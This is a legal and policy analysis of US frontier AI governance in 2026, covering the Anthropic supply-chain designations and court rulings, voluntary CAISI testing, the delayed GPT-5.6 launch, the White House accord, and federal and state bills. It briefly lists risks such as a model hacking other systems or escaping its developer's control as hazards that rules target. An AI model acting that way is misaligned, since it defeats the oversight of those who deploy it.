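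That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services.

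Amodei publicly refused on February 26, a day before the deadline Hegseth had set when he threatened to use the Defense Production Act. The next afternoon, President Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic," even for unrelated work.

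### Two designations under two statutes

According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, Anthropic received two designation letters on March 4, each citing a different statute. The company challenged both on March 9. Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, notes that a company excluded under the 2018 act has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

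| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The defense policy law for fiscal year 2011 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can use it | The Pentagon, for national security systems | Federal agencies generally, for information technology and related products |
| The risk it covers | That "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | That "any person" may sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
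| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Designation lawful by 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

### The August ruling in California

Judge Rita Lin had temporarily blocked the government's actions in March. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, which she read as covering hidden attacks by an adversary, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic had no access to its models once the military had deployed them, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before use.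 The government later argued instead that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version. Lin replied that many technology suppliers could do the same.

The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. The statute allows exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and requires the secretary to discuss those measures in notices to Congress. Hegseth's notices did not discuss them. Michael also undermined the Pentagon's case by emailing Anthropic on March 4 that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

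The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic, which made the ban the easiest part of the case. Lin rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Thayer, who filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, has a fair point about the Pentagon's needs as a customer, but the Pentagon could meet those needs by buying another model, which Lin's ruling allowed.

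### The September ruling in Washington

In April, the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military purchasing during a war. The Pentagon reconsidered the designation and upheld it in early June, as Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*.

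On September 25, the court ruled for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the 2018 act or the Constitution. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains the reasoning in detail, though CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case. The majority read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Under that reading, neither word requires bad intent, so the majority considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it."

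Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the act as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a supply-chain risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

Henderson's reading fits the neighboring words better, because "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" both suggest hostile conduct. The majority's best textual argument is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after writing "an adversary" in the earlier statute. But that change concerns who can pose a risk and does not settle whether an open contract term counts as manipulation.

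The two courts' readings of the statutes can both be correct because the statutes are worded differently. Their constitutional conclusions are harder to reconcile. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, out of the same dispute, yet Lin found unlawful retaliation and the D.C. Circuit found no constitutional violation.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Lin's decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since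 2018. The court appears not to have ruled on the request by early December.

### Could exclusion enforce safety terms?

An agency could try to exclude developers with poor safety practices. Whether it succeeded would depend on the practice.

Weak protection of model weights fits the definition of supply-chain risk best. An intruder who could alter the weights before delivery might sabotage the government's copy, which is a supply-chain risk even on Henderson's narrow reading. A developer's refusal to test for biological weapons risk fits badly. A model that could help a terrorist make a pathogen might be very dangerous, but that danger doesn't involve manipulating the agency's own systems.

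The majority's reading would make it easier to exclude a careless developer, because the agency would not have to accuse the developer of bad intent. It would also put safety-minded developers at risk, because a developer that prohibits certain uses, or trains its model to refuse them, could be said to "deny" the government a function. Anthropic lost in the D.C. Circuit over restrictions it considered necessary for safety.

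Both statutes also require the agency to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available before it excludes a supplier. In an ordinary dispute over testing, the agency could write a stricter contract or buy from someone else.

The financial pressure can still be severe. Anthropic estimated that losing its business with federal agencies and defense contractors would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Much of that pressure came from Hegseth's ban on outside business, which had no legal basis. But Lin noted that the Pentagon could quietly achieve some of the same effect by declining to hire contractors that worked with Anthropic. Such decisions would be hard to prove in court.

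### The First Amendment limit

The government has more control over speech when it acts as an employer or customer than when it regulates the public. But in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government work in retaliation for speaking on matters of public concern. Courts weigh the contractor's right to speak against the government's interests as a customer.

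Lin held that this more flexible test did not apply to Anthropic, because a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies went well beyond choosing a supplier. She added that the government would lose even under that test. Michael's memo said the risk had grown because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press," which was direct evidence that the company's speech had motivated the designation. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the terms privately. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had accepted similar restrictions for two years and had raised no supply-chain concern until the dispute became public.

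Under a safety clause, an agency can therefore reject a developer that refuses to let outsiders test its model, but it should not punish a developer for campaigning against the testing requirement. The agency would be in a stronger position if it applied the same written terms to every bidder.

Lin also found a due process violation. An American company with substantial federal business is entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond before the government labels it a security risk, unless there is a real emergency. An agency would therefore normally have to share a failed safety test result with a developer before excluding it on that basis. The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves unclear how strictly courts will apply these limits to military purchases.

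### What a buyer can require under the five duties

1. **Report on training and test results.** An agency can require this for models it buys, and the guidance on "woke AI" already tells agencies to collect similar information. Reports on a developer's other models would need a convincing link to the purchase.

2. **Report incidents.** Defense contractors must already report cyber incidents affecting certain military information within 72 hours. A contract could add dangerous behavior by the purchased model, including behavior the developer discovers with other customers.

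3. **Secure the model.** This is a natural contract term, because stolen or altered weights could compromise the government's own copy. The duty would cover that model and the systems that store it, not necessarily the developer's unreleased models.

4. **Submit to outside testing before release.** An agency can insist on testing before delivery, as the Pentagon and its cloud providers did with Claude. It probably could not make a contractor submit every model to testing before public release.

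5. **Delay or stop release when ordered.** An agency can refuse to accept or use a model, and exclusion can keep the model out of some contractors' federal work. Neither power stops the developer from selling it to the public.

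## Voluntary testing and the White House accord of 2026

Contract terms cannot delay a model's public launch, but in the summer of 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to accept testing and a delayed launch, and OpenAI agreed. In September, six companies signed a White House accord promising to check their own models. The administration cited no statute requiring the companies to agree.

### The May proposal for a testing period

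In May 2026, Ball and Frazier proposed a voluntary testing period as an alternative to compulsory vetting. A developer whose model had materially new abilities would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, examine it two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found that the model would expose critical infrastructure or local governments to attack, it would warn CISA. The government could then declare a significant incident and use the federal response fund to help likely targets prepare.

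The last step is legally doubtful. Ball and Frazier think the mass release of such a model would probably qualify, but the law requires that a "specific significant incident" be likely to occur imminently. Knowing that a model makes many attacks easier does not identify a specific one.

They expected developers to agree out of self-interest. If a developer skipped federal testing and released a powerful model days before an election, people might blame the developer for any attack on voting systems. Developers might also hope that a voluntary system would keep Congress or the president from creating a mandatory one.

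### What authority the testing center has

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards and has no general power to regulate companies. NIST's governing statute lets it do research and enter into cooperative agreements, and a law enacted in January 2021 requires it to support voluntary standards for trustworthy AI. Those powers let CAISI test a model that a developer chooses to share, but they don't let it demand a model, set a passing score or forbid a release.

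NIST signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, according to JBizNews' *U.S. Government Expands AI Safety Testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. AI Law Wiki (2026) dates the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI to May 5, 2026, the day Ball and Frazier published their proposal. The 2026 agreements cover evaluations before public release.

Because the Commerce Department also runs export controls, a developer that shares a model with CAISI could be giving the department evidence for an export restriction.

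### The order of June 2

President Trump nearly signed a similar order in May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had already invited AI executives to the ceremony when Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks lobbied against the draft overnight. Trump withdrew it, saying he did not want a regulatory "blocker" to threaten the American lead over China. The May draft offered the government up to 90 days of access to a model, and the final order cut this to 30.

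The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would use it to decide which models were "covered frontier models." A model that was dangerous only because it could help make a biological weapon would not be covered, because the process measures cyber capabilities. Agencies had the same 60 days to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners," whom developers and officials would choose together.

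Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit covers only the powers created by that section, and section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws, so agencies may still be able to block a model under those laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export control law to restrict Anthropic's models.

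### The delayed launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly in late June, before the framework existed. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked the company to start with a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Fortune (2026) notes that it was the second time in a month that security concerns had kept a leading developer's best model from general release.

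OpenAI agreed, and when it opened the limited preview on June 26, it said it was doing so at the government's request and had told the government which partners were taking part. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, citing The Information, describes a stricter arrangement in which the administration approved customers case by case. The difference matters legally because giving officials a list is a form of reporting, while needing their approval for each customer is close to licensing.

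CAISI carried out more tests, and OpenAI met with officials. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that OpenAI scheduled the launch for July 9. The public therefore waited 13 days longer than OpenAI had planned.

### The unpublished August framework

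The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Several senators wrote to ask for details. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published list of hacking tests could help attackers. But the administration could have withheld the tests and still published the procedure, including how it chooses trusted partners and what happens when a developer disagrees with a result. Without that information, a smaller developer cannot easily tell whether officials are treating it the same as its larger competitors.

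### The accord of September 29

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, is about a page long. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it. Microsoft did not sign, though it had agreed to CAISI testing in May.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord does not appear to be a voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, so it would not give them that section's antitrust defense.

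The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when officials met the signatories to set some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the new dates.

| Layer | What the company should do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems | Publish a plan by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
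| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor | Independently assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the other three layers and receive their reports | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also promises only that it "will aim to" have the board committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company could meet every December deadline by hiring an auditor, forming a team and publishing a plan, without testing any models.

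Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets the companies decide how broad and strict their own oversight will be. This seems right, since each company writes its own controls and hires its own auditor. The auditor's findings go to the company's board, and none of the accord's four layers includes a report to the government or the public.

Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it creates no legal requirements. A company that repeated the accord's promises to customers and broke them could still face a deception case from the Federal Trade Commission. The signatories disagreed with the White House about how much the accord achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's Amodei called it only "a start," while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility"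 for safety. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

### Is this licensing in all but name?

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration's steps together amounted to licensing, although no single step did. By August, it says, the administration was deciding which standards a new model had to meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it. The center sees the export order against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, and notes that OpenAI limited its launch two weeks later.

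Its most persuasive complaint is about secrecy. An administration could name one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other party's, or delay one company's model while approving a competitor's. The center has no evidence that either happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it had.

Some critics on the right share the concern. Lennett quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who called the June order part of the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and warned that officials might later use such arrangements to influence models' output.

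The administration argues that it works with companies instead of regulating them, an approach the vice president praised when the accord was released, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The June order disclaims licensing and sets no penalty for companies that don't participate. Voluntary testing also began in 2024, well before the export order, so fear of that order cannot explain why the first developers agreed to testing. The companies also have bargaining power, since Musk and Zuckerberg helped stop the May draft and later signed the accord.

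The testing agreements and the accord fit the administration's description fairly well. The GPT-5.6 delay fits the center's better, because OpenAI wanted an open launch and waited for clearance. But no known rule made it illegal to launch without permission, as a license requirement would have. The center accepts that restricting Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and a right to go to court.

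### When a request becomes an order a court can review

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can normally review only a final agency action, which settles the agency's position and has legal consequences. A nonbinding request has no legal consequences. A developer challenging the request would also have to show that the White House offices behind it count as agencies, since the Supreme Court has held that the president does not.

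The Constitution offers another route. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group sued Maria Vullo, New York's former chief financial regulator. It alleged that she told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would be less interested in pursuing its violations of insurance law if it stopped insuring gun groups. She also published letters encouraging insurers and banks to reconsider their ties to the NRA. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the case to proceed. Officials may criticize a group and urge others to avoid it, but they may not use the threat of punishment to suppress speech they dislike.

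The justices discussed four factors that lower courts use to distinguish persuasion from coercion. Applied to GPT-5.6, they point in different directions.

- **The official's words and tone.** OpenAI described a request, but the government's own message is not public.
- **Power to punish.** The two White House offices could not restrict exports. The Commerce Department could try, and had done so two weeks earlier.
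- **How the company understood the message.** OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" but did not say the government had threatened the company.
- **Mention of consequences.** No public account reports that officials told OpenAI what would happen if it refused.

On these facts, a court would probably see a request rather than coercion. That would change if officials had emailed OpenAI to say it must limit the launch or receive the same letter as Anthropic, even if they never carried out the threat. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that could not ban books but warned distributors about possible prosecution.

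Proof of a threat might still not be enough, because *Vullo* protects speech. The developer would have a strong case if officials made a launch depend on how a model discussed the president. If officials were concerned about the security of hospital computers, the government would answer that it was controlling a dangerous tool, regardless of what the model said. The developer would then have to argue that officials had in effect issued an order without statutory authority, as Truman did with the steel mills. That argument is plausible, but *Vullo* does not settle it. The government could reply that an agency may warn a company before using a power it has, and the court would again face the unsettled question of whether export law covers remote access to a model.

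### Who could sue

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. OpenAI could easily have shown such an injury, since the delay cost it sales. But a company that depends on the government's goodwill has little reason to sue over a 13-day delay.

A customer that needed GPT-5.6 might also have shown an injury, but it would have had difficulty showing that the government caused it, because OpenAI made the final decision. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to federal pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs could not adequately link the removal of their posts to that pressure. OpenAI's customers would have had better evidence, since the company publicly said it limited the launch at the government's request. Once the model was generally available, though,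 there would have been little for a court to order.

People who want stricter testing are in a weaker position. The June order says it creates no rights enforceable against the government, and members of the public could not sue to make a company hire the auditor it promised.

### What a company risks by refusing

Companies that stay out face no official penalty, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that they may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources or becoming trusted partners. A developer that sells mainly to consumers might accept that disadvantage.

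A developer would find an export letter like Anthropic's much harder to accept than a delay like OpenAI's, because the letter could shut down a product already on sale. OpenAI agreed to wait, but it kept its existing products on sale and could show GPT-5.6 to selected partners. The supply-chain designation of Anthropic adds another risk for companies with military customers. A developer's lawyers would bring up both episodes even if officials did not mention them.

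A developer that refused testing would also risk its reputation. If criminals then used its model, it would have to explain the refusal to customers, judges and Congress.

### What the companies have agreed to under the five duties

| Duty | What voluntary arrangements provide | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Report on training and test results | CAISI learns the results of its own tests, and auditors report to the company's board | No general duty to report to the government or the public |
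| Report incidents | The accord calls for companies to fix problems and inform a board committee | The accord's four layers do not require a report to any agency |
| Secure the model | The accord covers what models do to other systems, and the June order calls for protection of models that developers share with the government | Neither sets a standard for protecting a developer's own weights from theft |
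| Submit to outside testing before release | CAISI tests models by agreement, and the June order allows up to 30 days of access | A developer can decline, and the accord does not say that an auditor must examine each model before launch |
| Delay or stop release when ordered | OpenAI delayed a general launch by 13 days when asked | The government cannot enforce a request, so it would need another legal power if a developer refused |

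## How long executive rules last compared with statutes

The delay to GPT-5.6 ended when officials told OpenAI it could launch, and other executive measures on AI have ended almost as easily. A statute, by contrast, can be repealed only by another statute, which is the usual argument for asking Congress to act. The record since 2023 mostly supports that argument, though statutes also have weaknesses.

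### How an executive measure ends

A president can revoke an executive order in a day, but doing so does not cancel rules that agencies have already finalized under the order. If the Commerce Department had finalized its quarterly reporting rule in 2024, developers would have had to keep filing reports until the department repealed the rule or stopped enforcing it, even after President Trump revoked Biden's AI order.

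A letter is even easier to withdraw. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not have to ask for comments before lifting the restrictions on Anthropic's models.

Notice-and-comment requirements slow a new administration's repeal of a rule but do not prevent it, as the FCC's reversals on broadband show.

Congress can cancel a recent rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Agencies must send new rules to Congress, which then has roughly 60 working days to pass a resolution of disapproval. Senators cannot filibuster the resolution, so a simple majority is enough. The president can veto it, and presidents seldom sign away their own administration's rules, so a rule is most at risk just after the White House changes hands. A new Congress can review rules from the last months of the old one, usually going back to the summer before the inauguration. An AI testing rule finished in October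 2028 would therefore be exposed, while one finished in early 2028 probably would not. A successful resolution also forbids the agency to issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a law allowing it.

How long a court ruling constrains the executive branch depends on the reason for the ruling. After a court struck down the FTC's click-to-cancel rule because the agency had skipped a required analysis, the FTC was free to write the analysis and start again. The Supreme Court's reading of the emergency powers law in the tariff case also binds later presidents, unless Congress changes the law or the Court overrules its decision.

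A sunset date takes effect without anyone deciding anything, as the 2025 lapse of the Defense Production Act showed.

An agency can also leave a rule on the books and stop enforcing it. The Commerce Department did this with the AI Diffusion Rule.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department published this export rule on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, the rule would have created a worldwide license requirement for certain advanced AI chips and the first export controls on model weights. The weight controls would have covered only certain advanced models whose developers kept the weights private. Companies had until May 15 to comply.

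On May 13, the Trump administration announced it would rescind and replace the rule, which it said would have stifled innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* reports that the department told its officials not to enforce the rule but left the regulations unchanged.

Removing the text took much longer. The department sent a final rule to the White House budget office for review on February 26, 2026, then withdrew it on March 13 (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). The department had said in its regulatory agenda that the rule would rescind portions of the Diffusion Rule.

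In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, considered whether the Congressional Review Act applied to the department's announcement. In its decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO treated non-enforcement and the planned rescission separately. The department said it had only begun the rescission process and that the Diffusion Rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO agreed that this part of the announcement was not yet a final action ready for review.

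The department said it would not enforce the control category for model weights, but the category stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips deleted it.

In the meantime, exporters who broke the unenforced rule still faced legal risk. The law firm Pillsbury points out that the Export Control Reform Act has a five-year limitation period, so a later administration might try to penalize them. A company could argue that it had relied on the department's announcement. But a promise not to enforce a rule protects a company less than repeal would, because new officials can change the enforcement policy without writing a new rule.

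### The record so far

The table counts days up to December 5, 2026, for measures still in force.

| Measure | Date made | Date ended | Days in force | How it ended, or where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order on identifying foreign cloud customers | January 19, 2021 | In force | 2,146 | The Commerce Department has never finished the rule it calls for |
| Biden's AI order | October 30, 2023 | January 20, 2025 | 448 | President Trump revoked it |
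| Proposed rule on foreign cloud customers | January 29, 2024 | Never final | 0 | The order behind its AI reports no longer exists |
| Proposed quarterly reports by developers | September 11, 2024 | Never final | 0 | President Trump revoked the order behind it |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 15, 2025 | May 13, 2025, in practice | 118 | The department stopped enforcement two days before companies had to comply |
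| Supply-chain designation of Anthropic under the defense statute | March 4, 2026 | August 27, 2026 | At most 176 | A judge blocked it temporarily in March, then ruled it unlawful |
| Supply-chain designation under the 2018 act | March 4, 2026 | In force | 276 | An appeals court upheld it, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
| Order on voluntary testing | June 2, 2026 | In force | 186 | It binds no developer |
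| Export letter to Anthropic | June 12, 2026 | June 30, 2026 | 18 | The department withdrew it |
| Limited launch of GPT-5.6 | June 26, 2026 | July 9, 2026 | 13 | Officials cleared a general launch |

The oldest measure in the table, the cloud order, has survived two changes of president. It may have lasted because presidents of both parties want to know which foreigners rent American servers. It has also never required a cloud company to do anything, so there is little reason to challenge it.

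Biden's AI order required more, became a campaign issue, and lasted less than 15 months. The two short-lived limits at the bottom of the table are different because the officials who imposed them treated them as temporary. One lasted eighteen days, and even that may have been longer than the risk justified.

Parts of a measure can stay in use after the measure ends. California's frontier AI law and the main House bill of 2026 both use the threshold set in Biden's executive order, 10²⁶ training operations.

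### The state laws and the EU AI Act

California's SB 53 has been in effect since January 1, 2026. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new model. Frontier developers must also tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects whistleblowers, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

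New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar publication duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and a sponsor of the House bill described below, calls Illinois's SB 315 the first law in the country to require annual independent safety audits of frontier developers (Trahan, 2026, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*).

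Repealing any of these three laws would require a bill passed by both houses of the state legislature and signed by the governor, or passed over the governor's veto, so a new governor could not do it alone.

The more serious threat to state AI laws has come from the federal government. In 2025, the House passed a 10-year ban on such laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. According to Trahan, the White House then tried to put the ban into a defense bill and, when that failed, told the Justice Department to pursue states over their AI laws. None of this has displaced the three frontier laws, and no court appears to have blocked any of them.

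The European Union's AI Act binds American developers that offer their models in Europe. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. To repeal these duties, the Commission would have to propose a new law, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree to it. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but the dates for the general-purpose duties did not change.

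These laws are too new to prove much about how long statutes last. By December 5, 2026, SB 53 had been in effect for 338 days, 110 fewer than Biden's order. The number of people who must agree to repeal a statute is better evidence that statutes last.

### Where the difference is smaller than it looks

A legislature can weaken a law before it takes effect. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislative leaders agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amendments removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. As with the AI Diffusion Rule, developers never had to comply with the ban.

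Presidents can also decline to enforce a federal statute. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The ban took effect on January 19, 2025, and the next day President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it. He extended that order several times. A president who disliked a federal AI safety law could try the same thing. Companies would then face the problem exporters had with the Diffusion Rule, because they would still have a legal duty that the government was not enforcing.

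A durable law can still be weak. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that no frontier law or proposal so far requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. It adds that each of the three leading developers has backed away from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. The objection is fair for a law such as SB 53, which mainly makes a developer publish a framework and follow it, and would therefore keep a poor framework in place.

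Many statutes leave the details to agency rules. Only the text that Congress passes has a statute's protection, and a later administration can rewrite the rules by notice and comment.

### The case for executive rules

Executive action is fast. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic three days after the company launched its models. By comparison, the main House bill would give developers at least a year after enactment to publish their safety frameworks. A president could not wait that long to respond if a model were already helping people attack hospitals.

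But a statute, once enacted, can also allow fast action. The same bill would let the commerce secretary stop a model on a preliminary finding. So the argument from speed is strongest before Congress has acted, and for dangers that lawmakers did not foresee.

Secrecy is sometimes necessary as well, especially for hacking tests. A statute can let developers redact sensitive passages, as the House bill does, without keeping the whole framework secret.

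The argument that executive rules are easier to adjust is the hardest to dismiss. Biden's order let the Commerce Department raise or lower the computing thresholds. The House bill sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and lets officials raise it but not lower it. Officials must consider improvements in the efficiency of algorithms, but those improvements are a reason to lower the threshold, since they let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less computing power. Congress would have to pass another law to cover such a model. The sponsors may have wanted to assure smaller developers that no agency could extend the law to them, but as a result the law could miss some of the models it was written for. The EU AI Act avoids this problem by letting the Commission change its threshold in either direction.

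Executive power also needs limits, even when officials use it well. Besides disclosure and court review, the Center for American Progress suggests letting Congress override a restriction on a model, no matter which statute the president used to impose it.

### The federal bills of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it combined safety duties for frontier developers with a three-year ban on state regulation of how companies develop models. The ban was narrower than the one the Senate had rejected, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but it still met opposition from left and right. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes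 Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, who called preemption a "non-starter."

The two representatives introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It comes closer to covering all five duties than any existing federal statute does. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes three tiers of developers, each of which also has the duties of the tiers below it.

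| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, including security for model weights; have an independent audit every year; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
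| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Give a licensed outside organization continuing access to check that the developer reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level |

"Acceptable" means the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, including those in which a model helps with weapons or escapes its developer's control. An outside organization that found such a risk to be imminent would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary.

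The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it with a new one. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Anthropic had none of these protections in June.

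The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might prevent a repeat of the June letter, but the Commerce Department could say a future letter was about foreign military intelligence or a smaller danger.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) handles non-enforcement better than most federal laws do. State attorneys general could opt in and seek penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations of the reporting and verification duties, so a hostile administration could not simply ignore those duties. The administration would still have considerable influence, because the commerce secretary would appoint the official who licenses the outside organizations and sets the minimum requirements for safety frameworks by rule. If that official licensed no organizations, the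 largest developers could have no one to hire.

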